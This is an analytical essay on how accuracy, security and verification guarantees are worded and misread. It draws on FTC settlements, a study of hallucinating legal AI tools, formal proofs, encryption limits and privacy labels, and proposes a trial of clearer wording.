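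Customers may not see the lower accuracy figures. The FTC's May 2025 analysis described a requirement to post a statement about the evidence on the product's web pages, but the final order doesn't contain that provision, although one of its definitions still refers to it by title. The FTC also declined requests from two advocacy groups to require independent testing. It did require Workado to email customers that it had claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it lacked proof. The email doesn't mention academic text or either of the lower figures, so it doesn't tell customers where the tool is likely to fail.

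### Where Zoom's encryption ended

Zoom advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" for its video calls from at least 2016. On November 9, 2020, the FTC announced a settlement over this and other security claims.

With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the key, so the company that carries the call can't listen in. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Zoom kept a key that could have given it access to customers' meetings. The calls were still protected from someone spying on a café's Wi-Fi, but not from Zoom or anyone who could hack or compel it. The exception was Connector, a product customers ran on their own servers, according to Commsrisk's *Zoom ‘Undermined’ Security of Users; Settles with FTC*.

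Zoom's claim to offer end-to-end encryption didn't specify which machines counted as end points. In March 2020, a Zoom spokesperson told The Intercept that the phrase referred to encryption between Zoom "end points", which apparently included the company's own servers. The claim was true under that definition, but specialists don't use the term that way, and customers had no reason to guess that Zoom did.

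Zoom was also wrong to say it used 256-bit encryption. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found in April 2020 that meetings used a 128-bit key. Nobody can guess a 128-bit key either, so the shorter key mattered less than the fact that Zoom had a copy of it, even though "256" was the part of the claim that sounded most exact.

The FTC also alleged that Zoom stored some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days after promising to encrypt them immediately. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it didn't require Zoom to give refunds or tell customers that its claims had been false. The Workado order did require an email to customers.

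The FTC's own announcement confused meeting participants with users. It said that Zoom's "user base" grew from 10 million to 300 million in four months, but Zoom had already corrected the 300 million figure to daily meeting participants, which counts a person five times if they join five meetings in a day.

### "Hallucination-free" legal citations

Independent researchers can sometimes test a product before a regulator does. Companies that sell legal research tools had made some of the boldest claims about hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes Casetext's claim of "eliminating" them and LexisNexis's promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The tools search a legal database and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer with references.

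In that Stanford study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three such tools, and registered their plan in advance. The questions covered established doctrine, the law of particular places and recent changes in the law, and some contained a false assumption. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was 17% each for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool, and 43% for GPT-4 alone. In one example from the journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the Westlaw tool referred to a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

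These results don't directly contradict the LexisNexis slogan. "Linked legal citations" could mean only that each link leads to a real document, and an answer can still misstate a real case that it cites. The slogan doesn't define what counts as a failure, so a lawyer who needs a correct answer might easily read "100% hallucination-free" as a promise of one.

Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate is a share of all questions, including the more than 60% that it refused or gave an unsupported answer to. More than two-fifths of its remaining answers were hallucinations, so the 17% doesn't mean that its full answers were as reliable as those of Lexis+ AI.

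LexisNexis objected that its own data suggested a much lower rate. The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, because the researchers could not get access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for such questions and said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions its customers asked. It then gave the researchers access, and the Westlaw tool had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI.

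The objection about customers' questions is still fair. Magesh and colleagues chose questions to probe for weaknesses, so their rates don't show how often the tools fail in everyday use, and the products have changed since 2024. But the companies' figures are hard to use without the questions used to produce them. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, told Lerner, a Law360 reporter, that law firms can't compare products and are left with "a set of marketing claims". He suggested that firms use their purchasing power to demand public tests.

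Damien Charlotin compared old and new versions of legal tech vendors' websites and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's summary, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. His article, published by LLRX under the same title, quotes a lawyer who had to explain invented cases in a court filing. The lawyer recalled that the vendor had promised safeguards "to minimize hallucinations". If the recollection is accurate, the vendor hadn't promised to eliminate them, but the lawyer also had a reason to blame the vendor.

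A more cautious claim can also be harder to test. Primer (2024), which sells AI data-analysis software, added a note to an old press release to explain that it had stopped emphasizing specific hallucination percentages. The headline still includes the phrase "near-zero hallucination rates". A buyer could have asked how Primer measured a percentage, but "near-zero" gives no definite value to check.

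### What a settlement leaves open

A settlement usually doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. Pieces denied the allegations, and Workado neither admitted nor denied them. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, and a company may settle because changing its advertising costs less than a court case. The charge against Workado also covers claims that were unsubstantiated when made, so the FTC wouldn't have needed to prove the claim false. Saying that regulators proved the tool didn't work would therefore overstate the outcome of any of these cases.

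These cases also don't show how common misleading rates are. Agencies have limited staff and tend to choose cases they can support. The students' published results already contradicted Workado's claim, and security researchers had publicly examined Zoom's encryption before the settlement. An equally misleading figure from a private test would be much harder to challenge. The Stanford researchers tested products from companies that had made strong claims, so their sample wasn't random either. Estimating how common misleading rates are would require sampling advertised rates, including those nobody has complained about, and asking each company for its test data and definitions.

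## Ways of stating a guarantee, and the evidence for them

The Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain any error rate it advertises, but leaves the wording to the company. Software developers, standards bodies and privacy researchers have developed several ways to write such explanations. Each prevents some misreadings, but researchers have tested few of them on their intended readers.

### Lists of assumptions

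seL4's list of assumptions addresses readers with a technical background who don't know formal verification. In more than a thousand words, it tells them where a system built on the kernel could still fail. For example, a company that attaches a device able to write directly to memory learns that it must verify the device's driver too, or the proof won't carry over to its machine. The phrase "verified kernel" would give the company no reason to check.

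The page also explains that its seven assumptions aren't equally safe, which a bare list wouldn't show. seL4's developers know that one is false, because the formal model doesn't cover leaks of secrets through timing. People worked out which conditions the proof needs for the way the kernel uses memory, and the proof checker couldn't detect an omission. According to the page, an error by the proof checker itself is very unlikely, and readers should worry about the other assumptions first.

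A complete list of assumptions may not show that a theorem is useful. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an older page about the same kernel, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an extreme example. Researchers gave an AI system a false step of algebra to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's version stated both assumptions, that 3^x = 5 and that x is a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The theorem therefore applies to nothing, and the false conclusion became provable. A list of assumptions is more useful if it includes at least one real case that meets them all.

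Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say that a proof checker can't verify that the model matches the program or that the specification describes what people want. In one benchmark, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Someone has to check both the model and the specification, and explain how they did so.

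### Saying which parts a proof covers

A scope statement can be very short. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, an account of bugs in lean-zip, explains one crash by saying that nobody had verified the archive parser. That statement would have been more useful in the original announcement.

After the dispute over libcrux, Kobeissi proposed a method for auditing the verification boundary and practices for closing the gap between claims and proofs. He compared libcrux with Amazon's library on whether the developers systematically document what the proofs cover, run the proofs automatically, and tell users the scope. Accurate documentation depends on the automatic runs. Cryspen's status table, for example, listed a module as proved when the tool wasn't checking the proof. If software generated the table from the latest run, an unchecked module would no longer be listed as proved. Running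 the proofs takes computing time, which is why one libcrux check was off by default.

The word "verified" also covers a range of claims. In slides for seL4 users, Andronick sorts verified systems by the strength of the property, from "no division by 0" to full correctness, and by the distance between the model and the real machine. A product can rate well on one measure and badly on the other, so a scope statement should give both.

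*ProofVMM* (2026) proposes maturity levels for auditing proofs in Lean. To try them out, its first author spent two days working on an open research problem with the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model produced 21 theorems that passed the checks, but the main claim doesn't depend on any of them. The headline "AI proves 21 theorems" would be true, even though all five of the main claim's unproved assumptions remained unproved.

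Another result, a check of a schedule with 17,926 steps, passed Lean's kernel in about two and a half minutes but stayed at level L2 because the cloud computer ran out of memory while saving the file. A reader could also easily mistake that level for doubt about the mathematics.

No published study seems to have tested how well readers understand any of these lists, tables or levels. The argument for using them is based on problems that occurred without them.

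### A bound turned into a rule

An engineer can also turn a guarantee into an instruction. AES-GCM is a widely used form of authenticated encryption. Günther and colleagues begin with a proved bound on how well an attacker can tell its output from random data. If one key has encrypted q messages containing s blocks in total, the attacker's advantage is at most

(s + q + 1)² / 2^129.

This is awkward to use, because software would have to count blocks and someone would have to decide what advantage is acceptable. The draft simplifies it by assuming that no message is longer than L blocks, so that s is at most q × L. Keeping the advantage below a target p then requires

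q ≤ (√p × 2^64.5 − 1) / (L + 1).

In the draft's example, p is 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion, and L is 128 blocks, which is enough for an ordinary internet packet of 1,500 bytes. The square root of p is 2^−25, so the limit is 2^39.5 / 129. The rule is therefore to encrypt no more than about 6 billion such messages, or about 9 terabytes, with that key.

A program can count to 6 billion and stop, so the people using it don't need to understand the bound or even know it exists. No other format has this advantage. The main drawback is that the rule wastes some capacity by treating every message as if it had the maximum length.

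Rules also lose conditions. This one seems to imply that software can switch to a new key after 6 billion messages and then encrypt another 6 billion. The draft forbids using the single-key limit in that way, because an attacker facing several keys needs to break only one of them. Its limit for multiple keys depends on how much data the most heavily used key encrypts. If each key encrypted 6 billion messages, the formula would allow fewer than 800 million messages across all keys, which is less than the 6 billion supposedly allowed for one. With about a million messages per key, it allows about 4 trillion in total.

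The draft also warns that its examples aren't general guidance, that the limits assume no weakness in the underlying cipher, and that future research may change the bounds. A rule copied into a manual should therefore include its target, its source and a date. The rule will still be inadequate if the target is poorly chosen, as NIST's old allowance for triple DES showed.

An AI agent's harness could enforce such a rule by pausing after a set number of tasks until someone has reviewed the results. The number would depend on how many failures the company can tolerate, and the harness would also have to detect kinds of tasks that the tests didn't cover.

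### Guidelines, labels and registries for privacy

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-226, uses a pyramid to show what a buyer should check. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, and the protection they provide depends on lower layers, such as the security of the raw data. The guidelines also describe "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

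The pyramid is a good answer to sellers who quote only epsilon, but it takes time to learn. NIST says the guidelines are for everyone from policy makers and business owners to software engineers. In its press release, NIST says that comments on the draft helped it make the text clearer. But people who comment on a technical draft probably understand more than a policy maker who opens it for the first time, and NIST doesn't mention any test on readers in its announcements.

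Dibia and colleagues propose a much shorter label with two layers, a summary for the general public and details for specialists. In their interviews, seven of the twelve experts said that people often overlook the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee protects, such as a single visit or a whole patient. Suppose a hospital protects each visit with an epsilon of 0.5. A patient with ten visits is then protected only with an epsilon of 5, so an observer's odds can change by a factor of up to 148 rather than about 1.6. Specialists can also misunderstand the unit. After one release of location data, a confusing statement about it led researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than the publishers had claimed, and the publishers had to clarify it.

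The experts' priorities don't match the mistakes readers make. Of the ten experts who gave an opinion on whether the public should see epsilon, eight were in favor. Only three discussed showing the public the deployment model, which determines whether the organization ever holds the true data, though all three thought it very important. Yet in the experiments on readers, confusion about who could see the data was among the most common problems, and a table showing who could see it helped.

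All twelve experts supported a layered label, but the researchers had suggested the layers. The published prototype uses values from a Wikimedia data release and carries a note that nobody has evaluated it. The best evidence for standard labels comes from medicine. In 2009, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch reported two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a table that gives a drug's benefits and side effects in numbers. In one trial, 68% of people shown the tables chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those shown the usual small print from advertisements. A drug's benefit is easier to picture than an epsilon, so a privacy label may not do as well.

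Public registries collect epsilon values from many organizations. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed one in 2019, and several groups have since built their own. A registry makes it harder for an organization to hide a weak guarantee. But Dibia and colleagues found that existing registries often don't explain the unit of privacy or the effects of post-processing. Without those details, a reader might rank the 2020 census, with an epsilon of 19.61 for all its redistricting tables, against a phone app that reports an epsilon per day. One expert feared that people would compare the numbers because doing so is easy, and draw the wrong conclusions.

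### Numbers, counts and odds

Putting a number next to a phrase such as "very unlikely" adds only a few characters, and the survey in 24 countries showed that it brings readers closer to the intended meaning. This recommendation is better supported by evidence than almost any other advice about wording.

Readers who have to combine several figures often do better with counts than with percentages. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled 35 articles on problems of this type. People solved about 24% of the problems stated in counts and about 4% of those stated in conditional probabilities.

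The 95% in a test result creates this kind of problem. Few buyers could work out from the separate probabilities how far to trust a pass. It is much easier if they read, as in the earlier example, that about 133 of 1,000 agents pass and about 33 of those are over the limit. But to give these counts, someone has to know or guess how many unsafe agents are on the market.

Odds suit differential privacy because the guarantee limits the factor by which they can change, so calculating the limit takes a single multiplication. No one seems to have tested whether readers of a privacy notice find betting odds such as 3 to 1 easier than a percentage. Counts also have limits, since Dibia and colleagues note that people less comfortable with numbers often struggle even with explanations that help others.

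### The AI agent in three lengths

The invented claim about the AI agent was that "with 95% confidence, this AI agent fails on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks of the tested kind." To rewrite it, we need to know what the tasks were. Suppose the agent books business trips, and the testers gave it 3,000 requests drawn at random from the previous year's, without seeing a failure. A headline could be:

"Travel-booking tests put AI agent's failure rate below 1 in 1,000"

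People are most likely to drop the condition about the kind of task, so that condition belongs in the subject of the sentence. If a sentence reads "AI agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, travel-booking tests show", an editor who needs space can cut everything after the comma and leave a complete sentence about tasks in general. When the subject names the kind of task, cutting the subject leaves no complete sentence, so the editor has to rewrite it and may notice what is missing. A reader who stops halfway has also already seen the condition.

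The headline is still somewhat stronger than the test result because it leaves out the 95%. A two-sentence summary has room for that and for the number of uses:

"In tests on 3,000 randomly chosen travel requests, the agent made no booking that broke the customer's instructions, so we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such requests is below 1 in 1,000. A company with 10,000 requests a year could still average up to 10 failures a year. The result doesn't cover other tasks, deliberate attacks or later versions of the agent."

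### The no-crash proofs in three lengths

For Anthropic's proofs, headlines most often lost the difference between 239 test programs and the 123 libraries those programs call. A headline that keeps it is:

"No input under 64 MB can crash any of 239 software test programs, Claude proves"

This has two more words than Smith's headline. The words "any of" are necessary because, without them, the sentence could mean only that no single input crashes all 239 programs. The only part that an editor can easily cut is "Claude proves", which doesn't widen the claim. The headline does leave out the modeled computer, which the summary restores:

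Claude wrote machine-checked proofs that 239 test programs, which use parts of 123 open-source libraries, exit normally on every input under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. The proofs don't cover code that those programs never run, and they don't show that the libraries produce the right output.

The table gives each claim in full. The details of the agent are invented, and the conditions of the proofs follow the EconoTimes report.

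| | AI agent | No-crash proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Property | no booking breaks the customer's written instructions | the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| System | version 4 of the model, in the harness released on June 1 | 239 compiled test programs, including Claude's patches to the libraries |
| Assumptions | future requests resemble last year's, failures are independent, the scorers missed none, and nobody attacks the agent | inputs are under 64 MB, each program has one thread and a fixed amount of memory, and the models of RISC-V and Linux are accurate |
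| Number of uses | on average, up to 1 failure per 1,000 requests | no limit |
| Type of evidence | 3,000 tests without a failure, 95% confidence | proofs checked by Rocq |
| What would void it | a new model or harness, a new kind of request, or failures that the scorers overlooked | a change to the code or compiler, or an error in the models or in Rocq |

The last row restates some of the assumptions as events that someone could notice. A manager may not know whether "future requests resemble last year's", but will know that the company has started booking trips for school groups. Similarly, the European code of practice requires AI companies to name the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail.

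### Objections to fuller statements

Most people won't read the full statement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service, including one that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. A long document can't correct a misleading headline, so the short and long versions each have to be accurate on their own.

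The full statement is useful even if only a few people read it, as long as some of them are engineers, auditors or competitors. The students' published test results were enough to contradict Workado's advertising, although most of its customers had probably never seen them.

Another objection is that stating precise limits makes good work look weak. A kernel with seven published assumptions may seem less safe than a rival that publishes none, though the rival's customers have to take far more on trust. Buyers could address this by asking every supplier to fill in the same six rows. A supplier without a proof would then have to write "none" under type of evidence or describe its tests.

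The experiments suggest that stating a claim's limits reduces its credibility less than hedging it. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust only slightly, while stating the uncertainty in words lowered it more. In the study of generics, hedges such as "might" also made research conclusions less credible, whereas the past tense narrowed the conclusions without making them less credible. The trial of health press releases found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. None of these studies tested a mathematical guarantee, but their results support writing "no input under 64 MB can crash it" rather than "it may be resistant to crashes".

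The hardest objection to answer is that some sellers benefit from vagueness. A company with weak evidence has little reason to fill in the table honestly, and a standard format can make a bad claim look more respectable. Dibia and colleagues cite studies that found Apple's privacy labels for apps hard to locate and sometimes misleading. Better wording won't solve this unless buyers refuse vague claims or regulators penalize them. The benefit to sellers isn't certain, though. None of the six typical descriptions of differential privacy made people significantly more willing to share their data, even when the description misled them about the protection. Hospitals and law firms choosing software may respond differently.

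### Tested advice and untested advice

The advice in this table varies a good deal in how much evidence supports it.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put a number next to a word for probability | experiment in 24 countries |
| Use counts when readers must combine probabilities | many experiments, mostly on invented problems |
| Say who can and can't see the data | one survey experiment, with questions that matched the table |
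| Include caveats in the press release | comparisons of news stories, with weak support from a randomised trial |
| Give the main facts in a standard table | randomised trials for medicines, none for proofs |
| Put the most easily lost condition in the main clause | judgement |
| Publish the assumptions and the verification boundary | judgement, based on case histories |
| Turn a bound into a limit that software enforces | mathematics for the limit, judgement for its effect on users |
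| Say what would void the guarantee | judgement |

The trial of health press releases gives some indirect support to the advice about the main clause. News stories picked up careful headlines more often than separate statements about causation, which suggests that the wording of the main claim is more likely to reach the news than a caveat beside it. But the two comparisons measure different things, and the press offices that wrote careful headlines may have differed in other ways.

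### A trial with journalists and officials

A randomised trial could test the advice directly. Working journalists and officials who buy or regulate technology would each receive press releases about four guarantees, such as a failure rate from tests, a proof about a program, a privacy guarantee and an impossibility result. All versions of a release would contain the same facts. Half of the participants would see the most easily lost condition in the main clause, and the other half would see it in a separate sentence near the end. Half of each group would also get the full statement as a table. Each participant would see only one style, because someone who saw both could guess the purpose of the trial.

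The journalists would write a headline and a short news item. The officials would write a two-sentence briefing for a minister and decide whether to approve a proposed use of the product. Half of the proposed uses should be within the guarantee and half outside it, so that an official who rejected everything would not seem to understand the guarantee perfectly.

Two raters who didn't know which version each participant had read would compare the participant's text with the guarantee. The main outcome would be whether the text kept the condition the researchers had named in advance. The researchers would also record whether each of the six parts became stronger or weaker, how sound participants thought the work was, and how many opened the table. These extra measures would test the objections that readers skip caveats and that stating limits makes good work look weak.

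The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose 20% of texts keep a condition that was in a separate sentence, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 35%. They would need about 138 independent texts for each position of the condition. Texts by the same person are likely to resemble each other, so they provide less information than texts by different people. If each person wrote four texts, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, 66 people per position would be enough, or 132 in total. Separate results for journalists and officials would require 132 of each. Recruiting that many working journalists would probably be the hardest part.

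In a second stage, members of the public would read only the resulting news items and answer questions about them. One question might be how many failures a company with 10,000 bookings could have on average without contradicting the tests. This would link how people retell a claim to what readers understand, which earlier research measured separately. Because many people now get summaries from language models, the researchers could also give the same press releases to several models at little cost.

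If the results were promising, press offices could try the wording on real announcements. Starting with real announcements would be risky because press offices can reject the suggested wording, and such rejections helped weaken the trial of health press releases. If putting the condition in the main clause didn't make journalists and officials more likely to keep it, writers could go back to shorter headlines and put the effort into something else.
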